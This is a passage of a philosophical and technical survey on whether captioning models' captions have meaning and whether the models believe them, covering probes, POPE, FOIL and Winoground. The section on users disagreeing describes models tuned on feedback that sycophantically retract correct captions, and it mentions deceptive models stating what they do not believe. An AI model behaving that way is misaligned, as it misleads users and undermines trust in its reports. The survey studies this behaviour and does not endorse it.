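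Taking part in a linguistic community also involves being corrected. Someone who has called an elm a beech will usually change her usage when an expert objects. A captioning model with fixed parameters can't make a lasting change like this, and simpler ones have no way to receive a reply. A vision-language model can revise its caption when a user points out that the animal it called a dog is a coyote, but the correction lasts only for that conversation unless developers use it in later training.

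Language models also influence how people use language. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, cite evidence that words favoured by ChatGPT became abruptly more common in spontaneous human speech within two years of its release. They conclude that language models have joined the community that maintains the language. But dictionaries and spell-checkers also change how people write, and nobody counts them as speakers. The evidence that captions have public meaning is therefore stronger than the evidence that captioning models belong to that community, and a caption needs only public meaning to be true or false.

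### Meaning as a role

In *Meaning without reference in large language models*, Piantadosi and Hill (2022) dispute the first premise of the octopus argument. They point out that people understand "justice", which names no object, and "aphid-sized accordion", which names something that doesn't exist. A "postage stamp" could be invisible, larger than a house, or a scent that intelligent ants leave on a letter. We can recognise all these as stamps without having considered every case in advance, because we know how stamps relate to paying, letters and delivery.

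In their view, a concept's meaning is mostly its conceptual role, the way it interacts with other concepts. The symbol AND means "and" only if it combines correctly with TRUE and FALSE. The equation $f = m \cdot a$ relates force, mass and acceleration, and most people who use it can't explain what any of the three ultimately is. Reference is one optional part of a role. The octopus lacks the part of the role of "coconut" that covers what coconuts look like. People who had never heard of $H_2O$ also lacked part of the role of "water", but the word still had meaning for them.

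Piantadosi and Hill argue that text can reveal these roles because human concepts produced it, so a learner can work back from the text to the concepts, as astronomers worked back from the moon's movements to gravity. They also mention a result about dynamical systems, in which researchers reconstructed the shape of a multidimensional system from a series of single measurements over time. Text might likewise preserve more of human thought than it seems to.

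On this view, meaning comes in degrees, and captioning models differ greatly in how much of a role their words have. An early model that learned words only from COCO captions would connect "dog" with "sofa", "frisbee" and "grass", but would have had little chance to connect it with "vet" or "mammal", because annotators were instructed to describe only what was in the scene. A vision-language model built on a large language model gets those connections from its earlier training on text. Piantadosi and Hill argue that researchers cannot determine meaning from a model's training data or design, and have to examine how its internal states relate to one another.

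Critics object that a word can't acquire an inferential role without some contact with the world. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) argues that even theories which explain meaning by inference depend on moves such as pointing and saying "this is a cat", which link perception to language and language to action. Putnam raises a separate difficulty with Twin Earth, an imaginary planet where the liquid in the rivers looks and behaves like water but has a different chemical composition. Before anyone on either planet knew any chemistry, people on both would have drawn the same conclusions from the word "water" while referring to different liquids. Since the word's role is the same on both planets, that role can't determine which liquid the word refers to.

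Piantadosi and Hill can accept this, because they don't claim that internal relations fix every reference. But if the relations a model learns from text match those among real things, a little contact might be enough to connect the whole network to the world, and that claim can be tested.

### Do text and pictures lead to the same structure?

Merullo, Castricato and colleagues (2022), in *Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space*, connected image encoders to GPT-J, a text-only language model with six billion parameters. They froze each encoder and the language model and trained only a single linear layer between them on captioned images from the Conceptual Captions dataset. The layer's output goes into the language model in place of words, as in LLaVA's first stage of training.

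A linear layer can rotate, stretch and mix the image vectors but can't do much more computation than that. If GPT-J captions images correctly through such a layer, the image encoder and GPT-J must already arrange their information in similar ways. Merullo and colleagues compared image encoders trained with different amounts of language. The last column shows how often the caption named the right animal in photographs of 50 kinds of animal.

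| Image encoder | Language in its own training | CIDEr-D on COCO | Right animal |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Full captions | 54.9 | 59% |
| NFRN50 | Category labels | 36.2 | 43% |
| BEIT | None | 22.3 | 13% |
| NFRN50 with random parameters | None | 4.8 | 0.4% |

The row for BEIT matters most, because BEIT learned only by filling in hidden patches of images. Its captions were far better than those from the random encoder, so some of what it had learned from pictures carried over to a model that had learned only from text. But only coarse information carried over. With four examples in the input, GPT-J answered 31.7 per cent of questions about images correctly when given BEIT's vectors and 37.0 per cent when given no image. When the BEIT captions named the wrong animal, they usually named a similar one, but two random mammals would also count as fairly similar on the scale Merullo and colleagues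 used.

The experiment also relied on many paired captions. For BEIT, the linear layer has about 4.2 million parameters ($1{,}024 \times 4{,}096$), so it could have learned part of the connection rather than revealed one that was already there.

Li, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues (2023), in *Do Vision and Language Models Share Concepts?*, used a stricter map. They took fourteen vision models and fourteen language models and changed no parameters in any of them. For each concept they averaged a vision model's vectors over many photographs, and a language model's vectors for the word over many Wikipedia sentences. With the image vectors as the columns of a matrix $A$ and the matching word vectors as the columns of $B$, they looked for

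$$\Omega = \underset{R}{\operatorname{argmin}} \; \|RA - B\|_F \quad \text{subject to} \quad R^\top R = I$$

The condition allows $R$ to rotate or reflect the whole space of image vectors, but not to stretch it or move one concept relative to another. They fitted the map on 70 per cent of the concepts, then tested whether it placed each remaining concept's image vector near the right word among 79,059 candidates.

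With the best pair of models, the right word was among the nearest 100 for 64.1 per cent of the concepts, compared with less than 1 per cent for chance and two other baselines. The map's nearest word was the right one only about one time in twenty. Larger language models did better, and even 297 training pairs gave results well above the baseline.

The best vision model had learned from category labels assigned by people, so its training included some language. But MAE, which learned only to reconstruct hidden parts of images, still reached about 56 per cent with the same language model. Li and colleagues argue that training on images and training on text have only the world in common. That slightly overstates the case, because photographers and writers also share interests and group things in similar ways. For example, people both photograph dogs and write about them.

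The hundred nearest words are also a generous target. For one picture of a palm tree, the nearest words included "royal palm" but also "palais" and "palatines", which share little with "palm" except spelling. The method worked worst for frequent words. The best pair of models succeeded for 64.0 per cent of rare words but only 24.7 per cent of the 10,000 most common words, such as "dog".

Li and colleagues' results support the surprising claim that a few hundred labelled examples can attach thousands of other words to roughly the right region of visual space, much as Harnad hoped that about 1,000 grounded words could support the rest of a dictionary. The results don't support their stronger claim that Bender and Koller's example of the unconnected photographs is misleading. That example rules out any connection between words and pictures, and each of the 297 pairs is such a connection. When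 Li and colleagues tried to find the map without any pairs, every method failed.

### Later challenges

Much of the recent work tests the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, a 2024 proposal that models of all kinds converge on the same representation of reality as they grow. *Escaping Plato's Cave* (2025) argues that most of the evidence is coarse, and that the hypothesis's limits appear where small differences in meaning matter.

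*Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) measured how often a vision model and a language model agree on which items in a collection are most similar to a given item, known as its nearest neighbours. Agreement on a small, fixed number of neighbours fell when the collection grew from 1,024 items to millions. It stayed stable when the number of neighbours was always one per cent of the collection, but that means 10,000 neighbours in a collection of a million. Both models may group a picture of a car with other cars, but the vision model may match it to cars in the same pose and the language model to cars of the same make. The trend for stronger language models to agree more closely with vision models also levelled off.

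*Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) found that the trend does continue in newer models if the captions are clean and informative. But vision and language models still agreed with each other much less than two models of the same kind did.

Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026) make the most direct challenge. In *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*, they argue that no linear map can fully align existing vision and language representations. They trace the mismatch to the data, so they expect it to persist however large the models become. They also found fewer failures in vision-language models whose components were better aligned. This contradicts the earlier experiments less than it seems to, since a map can put "dog" in roughly the right region without preserving everything either model represents about dogs.

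*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) gives a theorem about when separately trained models converge. JEPAs learn by predicting the vector for one view of something from the vector for another. If pictures and text depict the same world, and the paired views in each kind of data relate the same states of that world, the models learn the same representation up to a rotation. Predicting the next word doesn't meet this condition well. A text encoder of 109 million parameters, trained as a JEPA, aligned better with vision than language models 660 times its size did. So the partial match between ordinary language models and vision may be due more to the language models' training objective than to a limit on what text contains.

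### Newman's objection

Suppose that a future model's word vectors matched the world perfectly. They still might not be about it. In 1928 the mathematician Max Newman pointed out that structural matches are too easy to find. Let $V$ be a set of internal states with a relation $R$ between them, such as "closer than average". Take any set $W$ with the same number of members, pair the two sets off with a one-to-one function $f$, and define a relation on $W$ by

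$$R' = \{(f(a), f(b)) : (a, b) \in R\}$$

$W$ now has exactly the structure of $V$. For example, if the vectors for "dog" and "wolf" are close together and the vector for "sofa" is far from both, we can pair the three vectors with three teacups and define a relation that holds only between the cups for "dog" and "wolf". The match shows only that there are three teacups.

Li and colleagues' result isn't trivial in this way, because they used distances that the models had already learned, and their map worked for concepts that weren't used to fit it. When they shuffled the words of one language model and tried to align it with the original, the right word was among the nearest 100 only about 0.1 per cent of the time.

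Williams (2025) argues in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* that a structural match between a language model and the world can be a side effect even when it isn't a coincidence. He discusses a study that found a modest but statistically significant similarity between language models' vectors for colour words and a standard three-dimensional map of colours. The models may represent colours, or they may represent only how people use colour words, with the similarity arising because that usage has a structure like that of the colours.

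Williams therefore asks whether the system exploits the match, which requires two things. First, the system's processing must be sensitive to the internal relations. If neurons differed slightly in hue, their hues might match some pattern in the world, but nothing in the brain would respond to the differences. Second, the system's success must depend on how well the relations match the thing in question. Distances in a frog's brain might match the distances between some asteroids, but that match would not affect how well the frog does.

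On sensitivity, he describes an experiment in which researchers extracted the vector that a language model added when it moved from "Poland" to "Warsaw". Adding the same vector for China could produce "Beijing", though it had no effect in 37 per cent of cases.

It is harder to establish what counts as success. If Poland moved its capital to Kraków and most people hadn't heard, "Warsaw" would be the wrong answer to a question about the capital but still the best prediction of what people write. Whether success means answering correctly or predicting what people write depends on the model's training, as it does for selection theories.

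Merullo and colleagues' system comes fairly close to exploiting a match. GPT-J's captions depend on the image vectors and are correct more often when the encoder's arrangement fits GPT-J's better. But this match is between two models, and we would still have to show that success depends on a match with animals rather than with what caption writers say about them.

### Colour words without colour

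People who have been blind from birth use words such as "brown" without ever having seen a colour. According to Xie and Alanwar, these people learn what animals look like largely from language, and their knowledge agrees with that of sighted people on most dimensions, with the largest difference on colour. One possible reason is that people seldom write or say what everyone can see. Bender and Koller similarly note that people rarely mention that dogs have four legs.

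The word "brown" still has meaning when a blind person says it. If she says that a white dog is brown, she has made a false statement about its colour. Reference through a community explains this, because she can rely on sighted people for "brown" as others rely on tree experts for "beech". On a theory of conceptual role, she also has much of the word's meaning, since she can know that brown is a colour, that it is darker than beige and that chocolate is usually brown. Both theories are consistent with her knowing less about brown than a sighted person does.

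Blind people's use of colour words counts against any theory that requires every speaker to have perceived what a word refers to. It is much weaker evidence that the octopus could understand words. A blind person has touched dogs, sat on sofas and talked with people about things they could both reach. Her colour words therefore join a large vocabulary already connected to the world, which the octopus lacks.

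Mandelkern and Linzen imagine Izzy, who has lived in a sensory deprivation chamber since birth and whose only contact with anyone is through a screen of text that responds to his brain activity. If he learns to write "Get me out of here!" at the right moments, most people would probably accept that his words refer. But part of the reason may be that Izzy is a human being with something to say, and nobody has established that a language model has anything to say.

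A captioning model receives numbers that record the colour of every point in a picture, so it can apply "brown" to photographs more reliably than the blind speaker can. But unlike the model, she can ask someone whether the dog is brown, and she knows why they might care about its colour.

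## Whether a captioning model believes its captions

A caption can be true without its writer believing it. Suppose an annotator looks at the photograph of the dog on the sofa and mistakes the dog for a china ornament. Her employer pays only for captions that match a list of expected objects. The list includes "dog", so she types "a dog lying on a sofa", which is true even though she doesn't believe it. A captioning model trained on her work receives the same six words it would have received from an annotator who saw a dog.

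### Meaning and asserting

In 1957 the philosopher Paul Grice analysed what it takes for a person, and not just a word, to mean something. Roughly, a writer uses a sentence to mean that a dog is on the sofa if she intends her reader to believe that one is, to recognise this intention, and to believe it partly because he recognises the intention. The last condition separates telling someone something from leaving clues. If she scatters dog hairs on the sofa so that her flatmate will conclude that a dog has been there, she intends him to form a belief, but the trick works only if he doesn't notice her intention.

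The annotator who sees a china dog may or may not meet these conditions. If she wants her employer to take her word for it, she has asserted that a dog is on the sofa. Her assertion is insincere but happens to be true. If they both treat captions as entries that have to match a list, she may not intend anyone to believe the caption, in which case she has typed a true sentence without asserting it. Someone who asserts that a dog is on the sofa is also obliged to say how she knows, if asked, and to retract the statement if the sofa turns out to be empty.

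Beliefs don't depend on meaningful speech either. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) imagine someone who knows no French but reads French sentences aloud phonetically. We can wonder whether her utterances mean anything, but she obviously has beliefs.

To mean something in Grice's sense, a captioning model would need intentions about a reader. Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, gives the example of Alice asking Bob which country lies south of Rwanda. Bob knows that a person asked, that she will hear his answer and that it will affect what she believes. Shanahan denies that a simple question-answering system built on a language model has any such knowledge. A model trained on COCO captions has even less basis for it, because it receives no question and its loss doesn't depend on whether anyone learns anything from the caption. CapRL comes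 closer, since it rewards captions from which another model can answer questions. But a caption, like a footprint, can inform a reader without any intention behind it.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that a language model's outputs don't even have literal meaning unless the model has the right intentions. They reject the reply that the outputs could instead get their meaning through deference to other speakers, so they disagree with theories on which a caption's words get their meaning from their history. Their argument depends on the psychological premise that models can't plausibly have such intentions. Intentions depend on beliefs and desires, so we can't assess this premise without an account of what a belief is.

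### Three accounts of belief

On a representational account, which Goldstein and Levinstein associate with Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske, believing that a dog is on the sofa requires an internal state that represents this and plays the right causal role. A state for "dog" isn't enough, because it represents at most a dog. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) distinguishes finding out which concepts are active in a system from finding out its attitudes to whole propositions. States for "dog", "sofa" and "on" might all be active whether a dog is on a sofa or a sofa is on a dog, so something has to bind them in the right order.

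The model's attitude toward a proposition also matters. If a user shows a vision-language model an empty sofa and asks it to imagine a dog there, the model may represent the same proposition, but as a supposition. The state counts as a belief only if the model relies on it when reporting what the photograph shows.

Eric Schwitzgebel identifies belief with a pattern of dispositions instead of an inner state. Someone who believes there is a dog on the sofa will say so if asked, look before she sits down, conclude that the sofa isn't empty, and be surprised if it is. A believer doesn't have to fit the whole pattern, and a person who fits only part of it may be in between believing and not believing. Chalmers suggests treating language models in a similar way when their verdict on a question changes with the wording of the prompt. A system that outputs one caption per image has hardly any of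 the dispositions in the pattern.

Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson take an interpretationist view, in which a system has the beliefs and desires that together best make sense of its behaviour. As Goldstein and Levinstein put it, the system's desires are the goals its actions promote, and its beliefs are whatever would have to be true for the actions to promote those goals.

Which belief would explain a caption depends on the model's goal. If the goal is to describe the scene, the model's caption could be explained by a belief that a dog is lying on a sofa, but if the goal is to match the annotators, the same caption could be explained by a belief that they would write those words. Davidson's principle of charity, which has an interpreter begin by assuming that the subject's beliefs are mostly true, doesn't determine which belief to attribute to the model. When the model writes "dog" for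 a coyote, the principle even favours a belief about annotators, because that belief is true.

The three accounts may not all be about the same notion of belief. Chalmers thinks there are several notions close to belief, and that disputes over which one is really belief are at least partly verbal. He proposes to study "generalized" attitudes, which don't require a mind. A thermostat may represent the temperature as 60 degrees and have the goal of 70, and in this undemanding sense a captioning model could represent a dog as being on the sofa. The interesting question is then how much more the model's state resembles a belief than the thermostat's does.

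### What a model can do besides captioning

A system that only captions takes in an image and outputs a sentence. A vision-language model can also answer whether there is room to sit down, advise a visitor who is allergic to dogs, and change its description when it receives a second photograph. With further equipment, it might control a robot that vacuums around the dog. Across these tasks, a dog-on-sofa state affects more of the model's behaviour, and an interpreter has more behaviour to explain. It also becomes less convincing to interpret the model's goal as matching annotators, because what annotators would type doesn't explain why the robot steers around the dog.

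Shanahan considers whether a user's photograph could stand in for the external world in such a model. He holds that a system has beliefs about the world only if it can update them on evidence from the world. He imagines a vision-language model that generates hypotheses about an image, checks them, perhaps by consulting a person, and then adjusts its parameters to stop making statements that turned out false. He thinks it would be less problematic to say that this model has beliefs. But most vision-language systems at the time relied on frozen models of how images and texts go together.

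According to Shanahan, a captioning model's words are merely correlated with images, whereas human words are causally related to the world. If a model outputs "This is a picture of a dog", it may have produced the word "dog" because the picture shows a kennel, even if there is no dog in it. He therefore thinks it might be prudent not to take literally talk of what the model knows or believes.

Shanahan draws the contrast between correlation and causation too sharply, since a causal chain runs from the dog through the photograph to the word whenever the model uses the part of the picture that shows the dog. The kennel example is a better argument than the general claim because researchers can test it on a particular model by removing the dog or the kennel from the picture. A person who glimpses a kennel may also say "dog" too soon, but she can check by looking inside.

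*Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024) corrects a common reading of Shanahan's earlier paper. Shanahan meant that the word "belief" isn't always appropriate for language models without caveats, not that they can't have beliefs as a matter of metaphysics. He writes that the word originally belongs to situations in which somebody engages with the world, finds something out and adjusts what she does. A person asked whether a pot is full of water can walk over and look, but a simple chatbot can't. The need for caution lessens gradually as a system gains access to images, then the ability to act, for example by running code, and then a real or virtual body. A vision-language model therefore calls for less caution than a text-only chatbot, but it still can't check a photograph against the scene it shows.

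In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) dispute the remark in Shanahan's first paper that a bare language model doesn't really know anything because it only predicts sequences. They argue that a system's goal doesn't determine how the system achieves it. Evolution selected for reproduction, yet people track the truth about many things as a by-product. Similarly, tracking whether an image shows a dog helps a captioning model predict the word "dog".

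Goldstein and Levinstein are more positive. They argue that language models meet five conditions that philosophers have placed on mental representation, including that a state carries information and affects behaviour. One of their main examples is Othello-GPT, a model that researchers trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Simple classifiers could tell from the model's internal states whether each square was black, white or blank, with an error rate of 1.7 per cent. When the researchers edited those states, the model's predicted moves changed to suit the altered board. Goldstein and Levinstein also argue that the objection that language models lack contact with the world doesn't apply to vision-language models.

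Goldstein and Levinstein hold that a believer needs stable dispositions to act as well as representations, and a model that only produces text seems to have few actions open to it. They point to PaLM-E, a Google system that joined a language model to a robot arm and could pick out a bag of crisps on request. They add that we would attribute beliefs to a human whose whole life took place in text. They also cite an experiment with a bargaining game, in which GPT-4 tended to ask for a smaller share as the responder if it had previously played the proposer. They find this suggestive but not decisive, and conclude that whether language models have beliefs and desires is still open. A system that only captions has nothing comparable to a plan, so their argument supports saying that it represents a dog, but not that it believes anything about the dog.

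### Four standards for "there is a dog on the sofa"

We can measure how strongly a person believes something by offering her bets, but this doesn't work for a language model because it can't collect winnings. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore propose looking inside the model, where researchers have much better access than they do to a human brain. They want to find a mechanism that tags a sentence as true or false, or with some degree of confidence, and that the model uses to choose its output. Researchers could look for it with a probe, a simple classifier trained to read a property from a model's internal states.

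Herrmann and Levinstein wrote about language models and general facts, such as the location of Paris. For a vision-language model, the sentence could be "there is a dog on the sofa", and the tag would have to depend on the photograph. Herrmann and Levinstein set four standards, each a matter of degree.

**Accuracy.** The tag should be "true" for clear photographs of a dog on a sofa and "false" for clear photographs of an empty sofa or a dog on the floor. Herrmann and Levinstein require accuracy only where we know the answer and expect the model to have got it right. That restriction creates a problem, because in easy cases an annotator would write what is true. A probe could reach 100 per cent on clear photographs by detecting the model's prediction of what an annotator would write.

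The same two philosophers had found a failure of this kind in earlier work. Other researchers had trained probes to separate true from false sentences, using statements without negation such as "Paris is the capital of France". When Levinstein and Herrmann added negated sentences to a set of common facts, the probes' accuracy dropped from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent, which showed that they had not been detecting truth in general.

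**Coherence.** If $c$ is the model's degree of confidence, $D$ is "there is a dog on the sofa" and $L$ is "the lamp is on", then

$$c(D) + c(\text{not } D) = 1 \qquad \text{and} \qquad c(D \text{ and } L) \le c(D)$$

Rewording shouldn't matter either, so "the sofa has a dog on it" should get the same confidence as $D$. People don't meet these conditions perfectly, and Herrmann and Levinstein don't expect models to. But if the probe gives 0.9 for $D$ and 0.8 for "there is no dog on the sofa", we have little reason to say that the model believes either. Researchers can test coherence without knowing what is in the picture, but it is too weak to identify belief by itself, since a set of predictions about what annotators would accept could be just as coherent.

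**Uniformity.** A probe that works on captions about dogs on sofas should also work on captions about cups beside plates or the number of boats in a harbour. Otherwise the model might have one mechanism for dogs and another for boats, with no general way of marking a description as true. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that this standard is partly for our convenience. A model with separate mechanisms would still track the truth in some sense, but we couldn't use what we learned about dogs to find out what it believes about boats. They report weak evidence against uniformity in language models, where the internal pattern that marked truth seemed to differ between positive and negative statements about cities.

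Under the **use** criterion, the model should rely on the tag as a believer relies on a belief. If researchers switch the tag for "there is a dog on the sofa" from true to false, the caption should change, and so should the model's advice to a visitor allergic to dogs. If the only effect is that the word "dog" disappears from the caption, the tag may be only a step towards producing that word. Herrmann and Levinstein warn that the right effect depends on the model's goal. An honest model and a deceptive one both do better with true beliefs, but they output different sentences.

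Use is hard to test in a system that only captions, because captions are its only output. Coherence is also hard to test from its behaviour, because the system can't be given a sentence such as "there is no dog on the sofa" to accept or reject. We can therefore learn much more by applying these standards to a model that also answers questions.

### Does the model affirm what it captions?

One simple test of coherence is to ask a model whether the objects in its own caption are in the image. Researchers already have many suitable questions from POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation), which *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2023) introduced partly because hallucination rates in captions vary with the instructions and favour short captions. POPE replaces the caption with yes-or-no questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?"

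POPE chooses absent objects in three ways. For the dog on the sofa, it might ask about an aeroplane picked at random, a person because people appear in so many photographs, or a television because televisions often appear with sofas. The last kind of question is the hardest for a model that relies on which objects usually appear together. *Efficient Contrastive Decoding with Probabilistic Hallucination Detection* (2025) describes the benchmark as taking 500 images from each of three datasets and asking about three present and three absent objects per image for each way of choosing, which makes 27,000 questions.

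A model that always answers "yes" would affirm every object in its captions, so it would look perfectly consistent. On POPE it would get an accuracy of 50 per cent and an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 67 per cent, so POPE also reports how often a model answers "yes". The balance of questions matters when comparing results. *Detecting Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Cross-Modal Attention Drifts* (2026) uses POPE and adds 9,000 questions about another set of photographs, with three absent objects for every present one. A model that always answered "no" would get 75 per cent of these added questions right.

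POPE compares a model's answers with the objects in the picture, not with the model's own caption, so a model can score well even if its answers contradict its captions. For example, given 100 photographs of dogs, a model might name the dog in 90 of its captions and answer "yes" to "Is there a dog in the image?" for 90 photographs. If these are the same 90, the model affirms every dog it names. If only 80 photographs are in both groups, it denies ten dogs that it named. To tell these cases apart, researchers have to pair each caption with answers about the same picture.

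Only some mismatches between a model's caption and its answers to questions count against belief. If a model says there is a dog that its caption didn't mention, it may have left the dog out as unimportant, as COCO's instructions told annotators to do with unimportant details. But if it denies there is a dog after naming one in the caption, it contradicts itself. Invented objects are especially informative. If a model writes "a plate of food and a fork" for a picture without a fork, then correctly answers "no" when asked about a fork, it probably didn't believe there was one. The word may have come from familiar wording and the answer from the picture. If it answers "yes", the mistake isn't confined to the caption, though a bias towards "yes" could also explain the answer.

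Questions about objects test only a small part of a caption's content. A model could answer correctly that the image contains a dog and a sofa, yet give contradictory answers about which is on top. *H-POPE* (2024) describes polling as more stable than scoring descriptions and easy to adapt to other kinds of hallucination. A fuller test of our caption would include questions about whether the dog is on the sofa, whether the sofa is under the dog and whether the sofa is empty, and would measure how often the answers are consistent.

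### When a user disagrees

Beliefs should also survive some pressure. Suppose a model correctly captions the photograph and the user replies, "That isn't a dog." A model that immediately agrees and describes a cat may still have believed its caption, since people rightly change their minds when a reliable witness contradicts them. How we interpret the reversal depends on how much weight the user's objection deserves.

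Let the model's confidence in the dog be 0.95, and let the user be right about such things 90 per cent of the time, whether or not there is a dog. By Bayes' rule, the confidence after the objection should be

$$\frac{0.95 \times 0.1}{0.95 \times 0.1 + 0.05 \times 0.9} \approx 0.68$$

The model should become less sure but keep its description. If the user is right 99 per cent of the time, the probability that the description is right falls to about 0.16, and the model should accept the correction. Repeating the objection shouldn't change this probability much, because a user who has denied the dog once will probably deny it again whatever the picture shows. A second photograph showing that the dog is made of china should lower it a great deal.

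The share of correct captions that a model keeps isn't enough to show belief, because a model that never withdraws a caption would keep them all. A better test is to dispute correct and incorrect captions in the same words. If a model withdraws 70 out of 100 correct captions and 70 out of 100 incorrect ones, it is responding to the objection and not to the picture. If it withdraws 10 of the correct captions and 70 of the incorrect ones, the difference must come from something about the picture or from the model's confidence in what it took from the picture.

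Tuning on human feedback is a good reason to expect models to agree with users too much. Herrmann and Levinstein describe it as making models better at telling users what they want to hear. A judge who prefers polite answers may reward a model for apologising even when the caption was right. The model could then withdraw the word "dog" while its internal states still carry the information that a dog is there.

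Goldstein and Levinstein think instability may be the most serious threat to the idea that language models have beliefs. One of their replies is that each conversation may produce a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires. This could explain why a model calls an animal a dog in one conversation and a coyote in another, but not why it changes its answer within a conversation without new information. Their other reply is that the model may have a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and may output things it doesn't believe. This could fit the apology well, but a defender could explain away any contradiction this way, so the reply needs support from the model's internal states.

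A model's captions can vary between runs without the model being unstable. If it writes "dog" on six runs out of ten for the same photograph and "coyote" on four, it may have a steady confidence of 0.6 that the animal is a dog and choose its words at random in that proportion. It may also be reproducing how annotators disagree about such animals. Asking the model how sure it is, and whether other people would agree, could help separate these possibilities, though its answers would also be products of the same training.

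Stoljar and Zhang (2024), in *Why ChatGPT doesn't think*, argue that ChatGPT doesn't think because thinkers are by nature rational, and ChatGPT isn't rational because it doesn't respond correctly to its evidence. A captioning model would fail in this way if it dropped a plainly visible dog from its caption after a user simply denied the dog was there. But people also give in to confident friends, so the argument has to allow for some lapses, and the question becomes how many a thinker can have. Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026), in *How LLMs Might Think*, contend that the argument fails and that language models might think only by association, without being rational. Such a model could go from "sofa" to "dog" much as a tune brings back a memory, and we would hardly call the result a belief about the photograph.

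Herrmann and Levinstein don't make stability over time a fifth standard. They note that philosophers disagree about whether rationality requires it even of people, and that methods for tracking a model's beliefs through a conversation are still immature. But they suggest that it may be reasonable to expect some stability within a single session. Stability within a session is what matters for captions, because most models keep no memory of a photograph afterwards. Any belief about the dog would last only as long as the picture, or a description of it, remained in the model's input.

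### Belief and consciousness

Even a model that met every standard for believing that there is a dog on the sofa might have no experience of seeing the dog. Chalmers thinks the gap between computation and consciousness is much wider than the gap between computation and attitudes such as belief. A complete record of a model's attitudes would therefore not be enough to show whether it was conscious. We would also need a scientific theory of how such states give rise to experience. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) similarly calls for more caution in attributing consciousness to language models than in attributing knowledge, beliefs and desires.

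Some philosophers think that only a conscious being can believe anything, so we would have to show that a captioning model was conscious before crediting it with a belief about the dog. Chalmers's generalized attitudes avoid this dispute because they don't require a mind. Schwitzgebel has proposed a modified notion, "belief*", for a similar purpose. If a model believes* that there is a dog on the sofa, we may be able to predict its answers and its advice to visitors, whether or not it experiences anything.

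## Tests that change the picture or the sentence

Researchers can test whether the word "dog" in a caption depends on the dog in the photograph by editing the dog out and running the captioning model again. They can also keep the photograph, change the caption so that it is false, and check whether the model gives it a lower probability than the original. Both methods create cases in which the rival explanations of a caption predict different outputs.

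The table gives these predictions for the photograph of the dog on the sofa. In the first row, the editor leaves the dog's blanket and bowl in place.

| Change | Scene-tracking | Annotator-predicting | Word-pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog edited out | "an empty sofa with a blanket" | "an empty sofa with a blanket" | "a dog lying on a sofa", because the blanket and bowl still suggest a pet |
| Dog replaced by a cat | "a cat lying on a sofa" | "a cat lying on a sofa" | "a dog lying on a sofa", if that is the more usual caption |
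| Dog given a fifth leg | Five legs, if the output mentions legs | Five legs only if a caption writer would notice | Four legs |
| Picture withheld | No description, if the model can decline | A caption that somebody might write for a typical photograph | The most usual caption |

Removing or replacing the dog can provide evidence against the word-pattern explanation, but it can't separate the other two, because an annotator would also notice the change. Giving the dog a fifth leg can separate them if most people would overlook it. Suppose nine out of ten people who glance at the edited photograph count four legs. The editor knows there are five, so the correct answer doesn't depend on anyone's description. If the model outputs "five", it is probably not just predicting what people would write. Ordinary photographs rarely allow this comparison, because the answer key also comes from people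 who looked at the picture.

Withholding the picture is a weaker test than it seems. A system that only writes captions has to output something, and its training never included a missing picture. It might base its captions on the scene in every real photograph and still write a typical caption for a blank image.

### One wrong word

In 2016 Micah Hodosh and Julia Hockenmaier tested captioning models on pairs of captions, one true and one false. A model passes if it gives the true caption $S$ a higher probability than the false caption $S'$ for the image $I$. Tanti recounts that accuracy was close to chance when both captions named the right setting, as with "a man at a podium" and "a woman at a podium". Captioning models also did no better than chance at identifying the wrong captions in FOIL, a 2017 collection of COCO captions with one wrong word, although people find the task trivial.

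These failures suggest that those early models were neither tracking the scene nor predicting what an annotator would write, at least for such details, because an annotator wouldn't call an obvious man a woman. Newer models seem to do much better, since FLEUR, the judge based on LLaVA, almost always scored the original caption above the foil. But FLEUR was designed to judge captions rather than write them, so its result isn't directly comparable with those of the early models.

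A model can also pass without using the picture. Its preference for the true caption is the sum of two parts:

$$\log \frac{p(S \mid I)}{p(S' \mid I)} = \log \frac{p(S)}{p(S')} + \left[ \log \frac{p(S \mid I)}{p(S)} - \log \frac{p(S' \mid I)}{p(S')} \right]$$

The first part is the model's preference from the wording alone, and the part in brackets is what the picture adds. If a model without a picture gives "a dog lying on a sofa" 500 times the probability of "a giraffe lying on a sofa", it will pass this item even if the picture adds nothing. Researchers therefore need to know how the model, or one trained only on text, scores on the same captions without the pictures.

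Tanti kept the caption but replaced the picture with a foil image whose captions shared no nouns with the original's, then tracked changes in the model's internal vectors and next-word probabilities. In a second test, called sensitivity analysis, he calculated how strongly the probability of the top word would respond to a tiny change in the image vector. The picture's influence rose sharply where captions usually have a noun, such as "dog" and "field" in "a dog running in a field". This unevenness is to be expected, since words such as the "a" after "in" are predictable from grammar.

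But the two tests gave different results for which design used the picture most. The design that receives the image only at the start was the most sensitive to tiny changes, yet its internal vectors changed the least when Tanti swapped the whole image. So anyone claiming that one model uses the picture more than another needs to specify how the picture was changed and what was measured. Strong dependence also doesn't imply accuracy, since a model that wrote "cat" for every dog and "dog" for every cat would depend heavily on the picture and always be wrong.

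### The same words in another order

A model can recognise a dog and a sofa without representing which is on top. Winoground, introduced by Thrush, Jiang and colleagues in 2022, tests whether models can distinguish such relations. Each item has two photographs and two captions that use the same words in a different order, such as "some plants surrounding a lightbulb" and "a lightbulb surrounding some plants". The model scores all four combinations of image and caption, and to pass on the strictest measure it must score both correct combinations above both incorrect ones. Four of the 24 possible orderings of the scores meet this condition, so a model that guesses passes 16.7 per cent of the time. People passed 85.5 per cent of the items, while the best model in the original study passed 14.5 per cent.

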